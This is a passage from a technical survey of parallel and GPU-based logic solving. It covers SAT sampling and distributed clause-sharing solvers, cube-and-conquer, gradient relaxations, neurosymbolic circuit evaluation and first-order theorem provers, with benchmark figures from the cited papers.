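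GPAP-S loses much of its advantage over CMSGen on rare outputs because it doesn't learn from failed attempts while sampling. It forced about two billion variables per second on every kind of test, on average 568 times as many as CMSGen, but most of its attempts at rare outputs fail. With 50 clock cycles and a rare output, it had to force about 71,600 variables per sample, while CMSGen needed only 10,900 because it adds a clause after each failure to avoid repeating it. The extra work reduced GPAP-S's advantage from 565-fold in raw speed to 86-fold in samples per second. On five of the rare-output tests, at most 0.41% of the GPU's attempts succeeded, and CMSGen was faster on a single core.

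GPAP-S does a little of this learning before it starts sampling. It tries single input values, then pairs, then triples, and whenever a combination fails, it can add a clause that rules out that combination. The trials are independent, so the GPU runs thousands at a time.

Nadel and colleagues also tested GPAP-S against two samplers, Demotic and Recurrent, that use the GPU as neural networks do. These samplers replace true and false with numbers in between, improve the numbers with gradients, and round them at the end. In these tests, GPAP-S's exact logic made better use of the GPU than their approximate arithmetic. On common outputs, GPAP-S was 2.2 times as fast as Demotic and 8 to 19 times as fast as Recurrent. On rare outputs, it was 85 to 147 times as fast as Recurrent. Demotic found no solution in five of seven tests, and in the other two it produced about three samples per second, compared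 with two million for GPAP-S. When solutions are scarce, a rounded guess is rarely one of them, whereas propagation keeps every value consistent with those it has already forced.

### Throughput without latency

None of this makes a single hard formula easier to decide. If about 3,000 warps share the GPU's two billion forced variables per second, each warp handles about 700,000. CMSGen handles about 4 million on one core in most of the tests. A single assignment therefore progresses perhaps six times more slowly on the GPU than on the CPU, but the GPU is faster overall because it works on thousands of assignments at once.

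GPUs directly help an engineer who wants 50,000 different solutions to a formula, but they may not help someone who wants to know whether any solution exists, because proving that there is none depends on learning from failures. The constraint solver Turbo does run a complete backtracking search on a GPU, but it assigns eight warps to each subproblem to save memory, so it can run only a few hundred subproblems at once.

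Nadel and colleagues suggest sharing learned clauses between the GPU's jobs as a next step. Researchers have done this for years on ordinary processors.

### Thousands of CPU cores on one formula

The most common parallel design is a portfolio, in which every core runs a complete solver on the whole formula and the first to finish gives the answer. The solvers start with different random choices or settings so that they don't all search in the same place. Without communication, a portfolio is only as fast as its fastest solver, but it does better when the solvers exchange the clauses they learn. In the six-clause example, one solver might find clause 7 while another finds clause 8. After exchanging them, both can finish immediately.

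Cores in one machine can share a single copy of each clause, as they do in the solver described in *Scalable Proof-Producing Multi-Threaded SAT Solving with Gimsatul* (Fleury and Biere, 2022). Each thread has its own assignment and so needs its own watches, but the clauses never change, and threads can read them without locks. Gimsatul solved 230 competition problems with one thread, 262 with two, 282 with four, 298 with eight and 308 with sixteen. The speed-up was nearly linear, with most versions solving about the same number of problems for the same total core time. But each doubling of the threads added fewer problems than the last (32, 20, 16 and then 10), because the remaining problems were so much harder.

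Mallob runs clause-sharing solvers across clusters. Every second or so, the machines pass their new clauses up a tree, where they are merged, stripped of duplicates and cut down to the shortest, and the result is sent back to every machine. Schreiber and Sanders (2024), in *MallobSat*, found that this still works well if all the solvers begin as identical copies, because small differences in when clauses arrive are enough to make their searches diverge. Sharing clauses contributes more to the speed-up than using varied solvers.

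The speed-ups are small for the number of cores. HordeSat, Mallob's predecessor, reached a median speed-up of 13 on 2,048 cores. *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere, 2025) tested a newer version of Mallob on 400 competition formulas, with a limit of 300 seconds per formula. The baseline was Kissat, the sequential solver that won the main track of the 2024 SAT Competition.

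| CPU cores | Formulas solved, out of 400 | Mean speed-up over Kissat on one core | Speed-up in total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 294 | 8.4 | 20.0 |
| 192 | 311 | 14.7 | 40.2 |
| 768 | 327 | 21.7 | 82.7 |
| 3,072 | 334 | 26.7 | 111.5 |

Using 64 times as many cores made the solver about three times faster on average and let it solve 40 more formulas. Easy formulas lower the average because a cluster can't save much time on a problem that one core finishes in seconds. On formulas that took Kissat at least an hour, 3,072 cores gave a 315-fold speed-up, about 10% of the ideal. That is a large gain for anyone waiting for one answer. In the 2024 tests, MallobSat also solved several competition problems that apparently no solver had solved before.

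As with Datalog, the measured speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. *Scalable SAT Solving in the Cloud* (Schreiber and Sanders, 2022) reports a median speed-up of 82 on 2,560 cores over an older sequential solver, Lingeling, but only 26 over Kissat for the same runs.

Some of the loss comes from repeated work. Solvers simplify a formula before and during the search, and in a portfolio every core does this for itself. Simplification clearly helps a single core, but Schreiber and his co-authors found that on 768 cores they solved 12 more formulas with all simplification switched off. When they had one core simplify the formula while the others searched, and then gave the others the result, they solved another 19.

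A cluster gets much more done if it works on many formulas at once. In the 2022 experiments, Schreiber and Sanders gave 2,560 cores two hours to solve 400 formulas. One schedule put all the cores on one formula at a time, in the best possible order based on measured running times. Another gave each formula one core running Kissat, which left most of the cluster idle. The Kissat schedule was ahead for almost the whole two hours and finished one formula behind. The best results came from a mixture, in which Mallob started all the formulas together and gave freed cores to the ones that remained. It solved 299 formulas in 4,378 core-hours, while the one-at-a-time schedule solved 295 in 8,102.

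### Does the shape of a proof limit the speed-up?

There may be a deeper reason why cores are so hard to use on one formula. Katsirelos, Sabharwal and colleagues, in *Resolution and Parallelizability* (2013), studied the proofs that solvers produce when a formula has no solution. The six-clause example gives a very small proof. Clause 7 follows from clauses 1, 2 and 3, clause 8 follows from 4 and 5, and the contradiction follows from 6, 7 and 8. That makes three derived results. Two processors could find clauses 7 and 8 at the same time, but the contradiction has to wait for both, so the proof takes at least two rounds. The speed-up can't exceed 3/2, even with a million processors. In general,

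highest possible speed-up = derived clauses / length of the longest chain of dependent clauses

The team had Glucose, a CDCL solver, record its proofs, and then removed the clauses that the final contradiction didn't need. A typical proof, from a hardware verification problem, was hundreds of levels deep. Many levels had only one clause, and everything deeper depended on it, so all processors would have to wait until one of them had found that clause.

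They then calculated how quickly an ideal parallel machine could rebuild such proofs if the proofs were known in advance and communication took no time. For one proof, of about 100,000 clauses from a planning puzzle, the speed-up was almost perfect with up to about 64 processors, and there was hardly any further gain beyond 1,024. A proof from cryptography could be rebuilt at most 100 times faster, and only with more than 1,024 processors. Across 154 formulas, the share of processor time that could be used fell sharply beyond 128 processors.

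To check whether this matters in practice, Katsirelos and colleagues compared the calculated speed-ups with those of a real clause-sharing solver on eight cores. The correlation was 0.51, so the shape of the proof accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The correlation for the length of the longest chain was only 0.25. They also tried artificial formulas known to need deep proofs, but didn't find the pattern they expected. They suspect that those formulas are hard for CDCL solvers for other reasons.

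In their 2024 paper, Schreiber and Sanders object that a parallel solver doesn't have to rebuild the proof a sequential one found, and may find another of similar size with fewer bottlenecks. They add that most of the clauses a sequential solver learns never enter its final proof, so its route is hardly the best available. Katsirelos and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They argued that parallel solvers follow the same search strategies as sequential ones and so probably find similar proofs, and they recommended designing solvers that look for more parallel proofs, even if this makes them slower on one core.

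Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. Fleury and Biere compared the proofs from 96 formulas and found that most were about as long with several threads as with one. That suggests the threads were mostly doing necessary work, but it doesn't show how deep the proofs were. In *On the non-Degeneracy of Unsatisfiability Proof Graphs produced by SAT Solvers*, Fossé and Simon found that the proof graphs of CDCL solvers all contain a very dense core of interlinked clauses, but such a core doesn't rule out shallower proofs.

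Proof shape can't fully explain the limited speed-up. The planning proof would have kept 64 processors busy, while Mallob's mean speed-up on 48 cores is 8.4. These are different formulas, but the gap is large enough to suggest that duplicated searching causes much of today's loss and that better software could recover some of it.

### Splitting a problem into a million cases

Dividing a problem beforehand can also make its proof parallel. In cube-and-conquer, one solver lists every useful combination of values for a few important variables. Each combination, called a cube, leaves a smaller formula, and CDCL solvers work on these formulas independently.

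Heule, Kullmann and Marek used it to answer a question about Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². Is it possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple has just one colour? The formula has a variable for each number, true for red and false for blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses:

```
x3 or x4 or x5
not x3 or not x4 or not x5
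```

The boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the positive integers can each be coloured red or blue so that no three satisfying a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. To express this as a Boolean search problem, each triple is given two clauses, one ruling out all blue and the other ruling out all red. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) reports that no such colouring exists. The search took about two days on 800 cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. Mathematicians had been unable to settle the question for decades, so parallel hardware contributed to a new result as well as a faster one.

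*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports reconstructing the proof from a million cubes in 508 days of processor time, or about 44 seconds per cube. With 800 cores, each would handle about 1,250 cubes, so a few slow cubes would hardly delay the rest.

The method depends on finding good cubes, and Heule and colleagues credit the rules they designed to choose cubes for this problem. A poor choice can leave two cases each as hard as the original, or one trivial case and one nontrivial case. Schreiber and Sanders report that on varied problems, solvers that split the search tend to perform worse than those that share clauses. One of them had a median speed-up of 5.7 on 160 cores.

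A GPU could run only a small fraction of the million independent cases at once, because each needs a full CDCL search with its own learned clauses. The solver in the reconstruction used up to 237 megabytes of memory. At that size, a GPU with 24 gigabytes would hold about a hundred searches, but it needs thousands of warps to hide its memory delays. A GPU might be more useful for choosing the cubes. Look-ahead solvers do this by trying out many variables and measuring how much each one forces, and Nadel and colleagues list look-ahead among the possible uses of GPAP.

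### GPUs as assistants to a CPU search

Several projects run the CDCL search on the CPU and use the GPU for more regular work alongside it. ParaFROST uses a GPU to simplify formulas. According to *TurboSAT* (2025), it eliminates variables and redundant clauses in parallel and also clears memory on the GPU. Schreiber and his co-authors put the speedups from this line of work at more than ten times for clearing memory and for recognising logic gates in a formula, but only about 1.5 times for eliminating variables.

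Using a GPU for simplification can't save much time in a solver like Kissat, which spent 86% of its total time on search in the 2025 measurements. Even if the GPU did all the simplification instantly, Kissat would run about 1.16 times faster. The gain could be larger if solvers used the faster simplification to do much more of it, but on 768 cores they were already doing more than was best for performance.

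*GpuShareSat* (2020) instead uses the GPU to decide which learned clauses the CPU threads should exchange. According to Fleury and Biere, it is partly based on the idea that a clause that would have exposed a recent failure sooner will probably be useful again. GPUs are well suited to the uniform work of testing many clauses against the threads' recent assignments, and the CPU threads can keep searching while this happens. Better choices of clauses could shorten the search itself, so the 1.16 limit doesn't apply. *TurboSAT* goes further by having the GPU use gradients to look for promising assignments, which a CPU solver then completes exactly.

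## Recasting logic as regular arithmetic

GPU engines for Datalog and propagation rearrange the data but still match facts and work out forced variable values exactly. TurboSAT's use of gradients is an example of a more radical strategy, which replaces logical steps with the sums and products that neural networks use. Some versions of this strategy can't guarantee their results, while others stay exact but first need a huge table or circuit.

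### Searching between true and false

A continuous relaxation lets a Boolean variable take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The clause "x or not y or z" fails only when x is false, y is true and z is false, so a program can score it as

C = 1 − (1 − x) × y × (1 − z)

If every variable is 0 or 1, C is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. If the search starts at x = 0.4, y = 0.8 and z = 0.3, C is 0.664, but the clause fails when those values are rounded to the nearest whole number.

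The gradient is the rate at which C changes with each variable: +0.56 for x, −0.42 for y and +0.48 for z. Moving each variable by half its rate gives x = 0.68, y = 0.59 and z = 0.54, which raises C to about 0.91. All three values now round to true, which satisfies the clause.

The calculation is the same for every clause of the same length, so a GPU can do it for all of them from thousands of starting points at once. The trouble is that clauses pull in different directions. The clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y" together require exactly one of the two variables to be true, and their scores add up to

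1 + x + y − 2xy

At x = y = 0.5 the total is 1.5 and the gradient is zero, so the search stops there, even though making one variable true and the other false would score 2. This is a saddle point, where the total rises in some directions and falls in others. Christopher and Gretton (2026) note that relaxations of this kind have a great many saddle points, and that every zero-gradient point strictly between the extremes is one.

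*TurboSAT* partly avoids fractional scores by testing whole assignments. One matrix has a row for each clause and a column for each literal, and a second has a column for each candidate assignment. Their product counts the true literals in every clause under every candidate, and a count of zero means the clause fails. The program uses gradients only to decide which values to change. Each clause contains few literals, so the first matrix is almost all zeros, and the program stores it in compressed form.

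Once a candidate satisfies over 99% of the clauses, TurboSAT keeps only the highest-confidence values, covering 20 variables in all but the largest formulas. It passes them to CaDiCaL, a CDCL solver, which searches for the rest on a CPU thread. Fixing 20 variables removes all but about a millionth of the possible assignments, which helps considerably if the values are right. In the best case, a formula with 550 variables, CaDiCaL alone took 1,245 seconds. With TurboSAT, the GPU took 3.9 seconds to choose some values and CaDiCaL then finished in 0.9 seconds, a 258-fold speed-up.

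*GaloisSAT* (Kim, Portner and colleagues, 2026) uses the product formula above, but also picks whole values, with some random noise, before scoring a clause. It cuts long clauses into pieces of three literals so that every thread does the same work. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or f" and "not f or c or d", where f is a new variable.

Both teams used formulas from the 2024 SAT Competition. The competition's score is the average time per formula, with each unsolved formula counted as 10,000 seconds.

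| Solver and formulas | CPU threads | Baseline | Solved within 5,000 seconds | Improvement in the competition score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TurboSAT, 179 with a solution | up to 141 | CaDiCaL | 165, against 143 | 2.3 times |
| GaloisSAT, 179 with a solution | 100 | Kissat | 179, against 157 | 8.4 times |
| GaloisSAT, 214 without a solution | 128 | Kissat | 178, against 167 | 1.3 times |

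TurboSAT's speed-ups on individual formulas average 27.3 times, but a few enormous ones can dominate that kind of average.

The larger problem is that the baseline solvers had one CPU thread, while the hybrid solvers had at least 100 as well as GPUs. With 48 CPU cores and no GPU, Mallob was already 8.4 times faster than Kissat on average. That test used a different measure and a mixture of formulas, so the matching figure is a coincidence, but the result shows how much of the gain might come from the extra CPU threads. A fairer test would run a hundred copies of Kissat, each starting from random values. *TurboSAT* asserts that random values would help very little, but reports no such test.

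Some evidence suggests that the gradients do contribute. For formulas without a solution, Kim and colleagues split the search on the seven variables whose values were most uncertain in their GPU program. Splitting on arbitrarily chosen variables gave worse results than not splitting.

With 3,000 starting points per formula instead of 500, GaloisSAT solved one more formula and its competition score improved from 242 to 175 seconds, while its average GPU time rose from 10 to 54 seconds. Using eight GPUs instead of two cut that time to 19 seconds. Extra arithmetic therefore does improve this method's results, though six times as many starting points reduced the score by only about a quarter.

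### Why proving that no solution exists gains less

Only one thread has to find a solution, and the program can then stop the others. If each of 100 threads has an independent 5% chance of finding a solution within a minute, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99%.

GaloisSAT uses a form of cube-and-conquer to prove that there is no solution, which requires all 128 combinations of values for its seven variables to fail. The whole proof takes as long as the hardest case. If each case independently has a 95% chance of finishing within a minute, the chance that all 128 do is about 0.14%.

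The gradient is also less useful here. It leads towards assignments that satisfy more clauses, but an assignment that satisfies all but one clause doesn't show whether any assignment satisfies them all. Fixing some variables to guessed values can also rule out every solution. Kim and colleagues generated partial assignments for formulas known to have solutions. Kissat found a solution from 79% of them and ran out of time on 15%. Nearly 6% had made the formula unsolvable.

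Kim and colleagues sorted the formulas in advance by whether they had a solution. Someone with a new formula usually doesn't know whether it has one, so Kim and colleagues suggest running both methods at once and dividing the threads between them. Each method would then have fewer threads than in the tests.

### What gradients can do without an exact solver

Christopher and Gretton tested a solver that uses only gradients. It belongs to a line of work that began with FourierSAT, in which true is −1 and false is +1. Some constraints are simple in this form. "Exactly one of x and y is true" becomes the product xy, which is −1 when the two values differ. Similarly, the product of ten variables is −1 when an odd number of them are true. Writing that constraint as clauses would take 512 of them without helper variables.

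FastFourierSAT moved these calculations to GPUs, using Fourier transforms to evaluate the polynomials. According to Kim and colleagues, it needs high-precision numbers to stay stable, so it can't take full advantage of recent GPUs, which are fastest at low-precision arithmetic. Christopher and Gretton put the practical limit at about 50 variables per constraint. Within that limit, the representation can be compact. One graph-colouring problem took 360 variables and 411 constraints, compared with 4,552 variables and 27,032 clauses in the usual form.

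Their solver found colourings for this problem almost instantly. But on hard random formulas with 450 to 650 variables and three literals per clause, it solved none. An existing CPU system that includes a non-gradient local search solves the same formulas quickly. The gradient solver could solve them only after the experimenters fixed 15–20% of the variables to values from a known solution. For a formula with 500 variables, another program would have to supply at least 75 correct values, which would be difficult.

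Extra constraints could also hurt. When Christopher and Gretton stated part of the colouring problem twice, in two equivalent ways, the success rate fell to about one run in a hundred. They suspect the doubled constraints pulled the search so strongly towards their own solutions that it couldn't move away to satisfy the others. CDCL solvers, by contrast, benefit from the redundant clauses they learn.

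These results fit the design of TurboSAT and GaloisSAT, where gradients supply a few values and an exact solver completes the search. Gradients alone can find solutions to some problems very quickly, but they can't show that a problem has no solution. A first-order prover would also have to replace its variables with particular terms before it could use this kind of search.

### Rules as matrix products

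A Datalog rule can become arithmetic without any approximation. Take the original four pipes in the water example and make a table with a row and a column for each point, with a 1 wherever the first point feeds the second. The rule that the spring supplies whatever its neighbours supply is then a matrix product:

```
                        spring  tank  fountain  pump  school
spring feeds               0      1       0       0      0
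tank feeds                 0      0       1       1      0
spring's row, product      0      0       1       1      0
```

The 1 in the spring's row selects the tank's row, so the product shows that the spring supplies the fountain and the pump. If water could reach a point by two routes, the entry would be 2, and the program would replace it with 1. Repeating the multiplication and keeping all earlier results gives the same answers as applying the rules.

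Pedro Domingos's tensor logic, a proposed programming language, extends this correspondence to tables with any number of columns and expresses rules and neural network layers in the same notation. Even in this notation, multiplying full tables can take far more operations than a join. A network with a million points and three million pipes has a table of a trillion entries, all but three million of them zero. Multiplying two full tables of this size would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 500 seconds at the Rubin GPU's peak 16-bit speed, even if the tables fitted in its memory. If every point had three pipes in and three out, a join would process only nine million matches for the same step.

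Storing only the 1s avoids nearly all this work, but it brings back the scattered reads that made logic awkward for GPUs. Dense matrices therefore suit small sets of objects with many connections between them. They also need a fixed list of objects, so the depth of nested terms would again have to be limited.

### Compiling rules into circuits

Systems that combine rules with neural networks often need probabilities as well as true and false. Suppose a network outputs a probability of 0.5 for each of a, b and c, which are independent, and a rule requires both "a or b" and "a or c". Each condition has a probability of 0.75, but multiplying the two gives 0.5625, which is wrong because both conditions depend on a.

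Rewriting the rule as two cases that exclude each other gives the right answer. Either a is true, or a is false and b and c are both true. The probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. This calculation is a circuit of additions and multiplications, so a program can pass gradients back through it to train the network. Unlike a relaxed SAT formula, the circuit gives the exact probability.

The standard software evaluated such circuits one node at a time. Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *KLay*, instead arrange the nodes in layers, so that each layer needs only the results of the one before. Two lists of numbers describe a layer. One says which values to fetch, and the other says where to combine them. For the example, with a, not a, b and c as inputs 1 to 4, the lists are

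```
multiply:  fetch 1, 2, 3, 4    combine in places 1, 2, 2, 2    gives 0.5 and 0.125
add:       fetch 1, 2          combine in places 1, 1          gives 0.625
```

Standard neural-network software already has fast GPU routines for both operations. Dense matrix multiplication would be impractical here, because in the largest circuits that Maene and colleagues tested, fewer than one in a million of the possible connections between layers existed.

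They timed one forward and one backward pass with batches of 128 examples on an RTX 4090 GPU and a desktop CPU. Times are in milliseconds.

| Task | Nodes in the original circuit | One node at a time, CPU | One node at a time, GPU | KLay, CPU | KLay, GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking a 4 × 4 sudoku | 2,408 | 17 | 43 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Finding a path on a 4 × 4 grid | 6,610 | 46 | 108 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
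| Finding a path on a 12 × 12 game map | 1,110,234 | 11,485 | 18,931 | 18.55 | 1.59 |

On the game map, KLay on the GPU was about 7,200 times faster than the usual method on the CPU. The new data layout accounted for a factor of about 620, and the GPU for a factor of about 12. The usual method was slower on the GPU than on the CPU. On the small circuits, KLay gained little or nothing from the GPU, because their few thousand nodes are spread over two dozen or more layers, which leaves most of the chip idle. On the game map, the logic took less time than the neural network, which needed 2.8 milliseconds, so speeding up the logic further would save little time.

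*DeepLog* (2026) uses KLay for its circuits, and its GPU version was the fastest in a comparison on adding handwritten numbers. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) describes how a user can switch between probabilities and other logics by changing the circuit's operations. Valentin, Genevès and colleagues explain in *DPNL* (2026) that Dolphin, by contrast, keeps the symbolic reasoning on the CPU and moves only the probability and gradient calculations to the GPU.

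All these timings either leave out the hardest step, rewriting a rule into cases that exclude one another, or spread the time it takes over many runs. That step is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a Boolean formula, which is generally harder than finding one. The circuits can also become very large. Maene and colleagues report that the circuit for adding two handwritten numbers has 776 nodes when each number has one digit, 12,660 with two digits and 1,015,867 with three. If that growth continued, a larger GPU could handle at most an extra digit or so.

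Slow compilation can still be worthwhile for training, since the circuit stays the same while the network's probabilities change. XLOG, the GPU logic engine by Dubrovin and colleagues, took 71.7 seconds for its first pass through a small set of training images and 0.25 seconds for each later one. Most of the extra time in the first pass probably comes from checking the circuit rather than building it. XLOG uses a SAT solver on the GPU to prove that no assignment gives the formula and the circuit different truth values. On a set of test programs, this check took about 99% of the compilation time.

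The check guards against compiler errors that would corrupt every later answer, but it makes XLOG a poor choice for a single small question. On five small programs, XLOG gave the same answers as ProbLog2, a CPU system for probabilistic logic, but was 45 to 100 times slower.

### Searching lazily instead

Valentin and colleagues argue that a program often doesn't need the whole circuit. Their method, DPNL, fixes one uncertain value at a time and checks whether the answer is already determined.

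Suppose each of the four pipes in the water example works with probability 0.9, and we want the probability that water reaches the school. The pipes can be working or broken in 16 combinations. If the pipe from the spring to the tank is broken, the school gets no water whatever the state of the other three, so DPNL rules out eight combinations at once. If that pipe works, DPNL checks the pipe from the tank to the pump and, if that works too, the one from the pump to the school. It needs only four cases and never checks the fountain's pipe. The probability is 0.9³, or 0.729.

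The method can also stop early and still give a guaranteed range for the probability. After the first case, the probability is at most 0.9, and after the second, it is at most 0.81. The cases left unexplored when it stops determine the exact width of the range.

DPNL's advantage grows with the size of the problem. Valentin and colleagues compared it with two exact CPU systems on training a network to add handwritten numbers. DeepProbLog, which combines neural networks with a probabilistic version of Prolog, finished within the time limit only for two-digit numbers, and the exact version of Scallop didn't finish even those. DPNL handled four-digit numbers exactly, taking 6.1 seconds of reasoning per training example. When allowed to stop early, it took 0.27 seconds and was almost as accurate. Stopping early also let it handle numbers of up to eight digits. At that size, a neural network trained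 to imitate the reasoning was more than fifty times faster and nearly as accurate on average, but it gave no guaranteed range.

These tests don't include KLay, so it isn't clear which approach is better where both work. A rough comparison favours the GPU on small problems. KLay trained on two-digit numbers in 1.25 seconds per pass through the data. If each pass used all 60,000 images in the standard training set, that is less than 0.1 milliseconds per example, compared with 30 milliseconds for exact reasoning in DPNL. The hardware and training settings differed, but it is hard to explain a gap of several hundred times by those differences alone. With four digits, the full circuit may be too large to build, in which case a GPU's speed at evaluating it wouldn't help.

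Valentin and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, and think GPU techniques could speed up DPNL too. That may be difficult, because lazy search saves work by making different decisions in each case, which causes divergence on a GPU. A program could perhaps search lazily until the remaining cases were small, then compile those into circuits of similar shape.

### Packing exact tests into bits

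Logic can be recast as regular arithmetic without fractions or large tables. A single "and" or "or" instruction on two 64-bit words performs 64 logical operations at once and gives exact results. Mojtaba Valizadeh, Martin Berger and colleagues have used GPUs in this way to search for regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, and for formulas of temporal logic, which describe how a system behaves over time.

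For temporal logic, the input is a set of recorded runs, some good and some bad, and the goal is the shortest formula that holds for all the good runs and none of the bad ones. Suppose an alarm sounds only at the sixth of eight moments. The word 00000100 records this. To find out when the statement "the alarm will sound now or later" is true, the program shifts the word to the left and combines it with the original, doubling the distance each time:

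```
alarm sounds now         00000100
after a shift of 1       00001100
after a shift of 2       00111100
after a shift of 4       11111100
```

The statement is true at the first six moments. Every formula of this kind takes the same three shifts, whatever the recording contains, so the threads of a warp never diverge. A recording of 64 moments takes six shifts.

The search starts with the simplest formulas and combines them into longer ones. "The alarm sounds and the door is open" takes one "and" between two stored words, and a GPU can try millions of such pairs independently. If two formulas have the same words on every recording, the program can discard the longer one, because replacing it with the shorter one inside any larger formula changes nothing on those recordings. The search is exact and finds the shortest formula if it has enough time and memory.

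Memory is likely to run out first. With ten recordings of 64 moments each, every stored formula takes 80 bytes, so a billion formulas fill 80 gigabytes, about all the memory of an H100. Those formulas can be combined in around 10¹⁸ pairs, so a GPU with ten times the memory might reach only slightly longer formulas. The method also needs a fixed, finite set of recordings. A theorem about all whole numbers has no finite list of cases to pack into machine words, so a prover for such theorems has to handle variables and nested terms directly.

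## First-order theorem provers

First-order logic allows both nested terms, which Datalog leaves out, and variables that stand for objects, which SAT leaves out. Its provers therefore have to choose among an unlimited number of possible conclusions. Vampire and E are two of the best-known provers. *The Vampire Diary* (2025) reports that Vampire proved more problems than any other system in every division of CASC-J12, the 2024 world championship.

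### How the search works

Both provers work forwards from the negated goal towards a contradiction. They store formulas as clauses, as SAT solvers do, except that the literals can contain terms and variables. Bonacina, in *Parallel Theorem Proving*, describes the loop that most such programs use. The prover keeps a list of processed clauses and a list of waiting ones, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick the most promising waiting clause, judged by its length, its age or some other rule of thumb. This is the given clause.
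2. Add it to the processed list and combine it with the clauses there in every way the inference rules allow.
3. Simplify each new clause with the help of stored ones, and discard it if it is redundant.
4. Use each surviving clause to simplify or delete older ones, then put it on the waiting list.

The main inference rule for equations is superposition, which uses one equation to replace part of another. Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026), in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted*, give an example that combines an equation with itself:

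```
f(f(X)) = g(X)
```

If f is a quarter turn and g a half turn, this says that two quarter turns make a half turn. The prover makes a second copy with a fresh variable, f(f(Y)) = g(Y), and looks inside it for a term that unifies with f(f(X)). The inner term f(Y) does, with Y = f(X). That substitution turns the second copy into

```
f(f(f(X))) = g(f(X))
```

By the first copy, the inner f(f(X)) equals g(X). Replacing it gives

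```
f(g(X)) = g(f(X))
```

So a half turn followed by a quarter turn has the same effect as a quarter turn followed by a half turn.

The prover also ranks terms, roughly by size, and replaces larger terms with smaller ones so that it doesn't loop. If f(f(X)) ranks above g(X), the prover can use the original equation to simplify p(f(f(a))) to p(g(a)). It then deletes the longer clause. Kovács and colleagues define a clause as redundant if it follows from strictly smaller clauses in the set.

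Vampire also has a rule called "parallel superposition", which runs on a single processor and is parallel only in that it replaces every copy of a term in one step. Given b = a, it turns h(b, a, b) ≠ h(a, b, a) into h(a, a, a) ≠ h(a, a, a), which is a contradiction.

### Why the steps interfere with one another

Many steps in the loop are independent. The prover can try to unify the given clause with every processed clause at once, and it can test many new clauses for redundancy in parallel. Unification is P-complete, but the individual terms are usually small.

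Some of those tests are small searches, though. One clause subsumes another, making it redundant, if some choice of values for its variables turns it into part of the other. Take these two:

```
p(X, Y) or p(Y, Z)
p(a, b) or p(c, a) or q(d)
```

Matching p(X, Y) with p(a, b) sets Y to b, but then p(Y, Z) has no match, because no literal in the second clause starts with p(b. The prover has to go back and match p(X, Y) with p(c, a) instead. This sets Y to a, and p(Y, Z) then matches p(a, b). *SAT Solving for Variants of First-Order Subsumption* (2024) uses a SAT solver to make such choices. On a GPU, searches like this would cause divergence. Osama and Wijs (2019) ran subsumption tests on a GPU, but for SAT formulas, where the program has no values to choose.

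The harder problem is that clauses keep changing. Processors that only derive new clauses can safely share the old ones. But while one processor is deriving clauses from an old one, another may find that the old clause is redundant. The clauses derived from it are then redundant too, so the simplification should have come first. Bonacina considers this the most troublesome kind of conflict in parallel provers.

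ROO, an early parallel prover, let only one process change the shared clauses. The other processes each took a given clause, derived its consequences and left them in a queue. Lusk, McCune and Slaney (1992), in *ROO*, report a near-linear speed-up over Otter, the sequential prover they started from, and their technical report, *Roo*, specifies that this was on large problems. Bonacina's account is less favourable, because provers of this kind spend most of their time simplifying clauses, and the one process in charge of that could fall behind while the others sat idle. The two accounts are compatible if the large problems needed little simplification of old clauses. Such simplification matters most for problems with equations.

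E uses a variant of the loop that simplifies each waiting clause only when it picks that clause, which leaves less shared work after every inference. The bottleneck may therefore be smaller than the old results suggest, but according to Bonacina, nobody has tried ROO's approach with this variant.

### Searching a million clauses

Provers avoid most unification attempts by keeping terms in indexes. A typical index is a tree that sorts terms by symbol and has a separate branch for variables. To find terms that unify with p(b, Y), the prover follows the branch for p, then the branches for b and for a variable. It finds p(X, a), which a lookup by equal values would miss, and never visits terms whose first argument begins with c or d.

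If the prover had a million stored clauses and each of the first three symbols it checked ruled out 90% of the remaining clauses, the index would leave 1,000 candidates. A GPU that tried all million would do a thousand times as many tests, and 999,000 of them would only reject clauses the index had skipped.

That might still be fast. If the GPU reads 32 bytes for the first comparison with each clause, it reads 32 million bytes, which would take the Rubin GPU 1.7 microseconds at full bandwidth. But superposition can apply anywhere inside a term, so each clause may need ten or more comparisons. If the 1,000 candidates yield 1,000 new clauses, testing those against everything stored takes another billion comparisons, and the conclusions would be the same as with the index.

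*Superposition with Delayed Unification* (Bhayat, Schoisswohl and Rawson, 2024) describes maintaining indexes as one of the most time-consuming operations in a prover. In Vampire, which uses a SAT solver to help organise the search, a single change in the solver can add or remove thousands of indexed terms. Brute-force search on a GPU has the advantage that the plain list it scans would need far less upkeep.

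Bhayat and colleagues tested a much simpler index in Vampire, a hash table that checks only whether two terms start with the same symbol. Suppose the prover is using f(g(a, b)) = t to rewrite f(g(a, X)) ≠ t. Normal superposition unifies the terms by setting X to b. The modified prover does the rewrite without unifying them first, because both terms start with f, and adds the unsolved part, g(a, X) ≠ g(a, b), to the conclusion for later inferences to solve. The researchers gave each version 100 seconds of processor time on each of 500 competition problems.

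| Version of Vampire | Problems solved, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| Standard, with full indexes and immediate unification | 430 |
| Hash tables, with unification delayed | 238 |
| A rough filter on more of each term's symbols, with unification delayed | 255 |
| The same filter, with the simplest equations solved at once | 322 |

Looking up terms took less computation, but the prover accumulated clauses whose terms could never unify. A GPU could unify the candidates right after the lookup and discard the failures, so it needn't have this problem. The experiment is better evidence of how much harm useless clauses do than of how fast brute-force unification would be.

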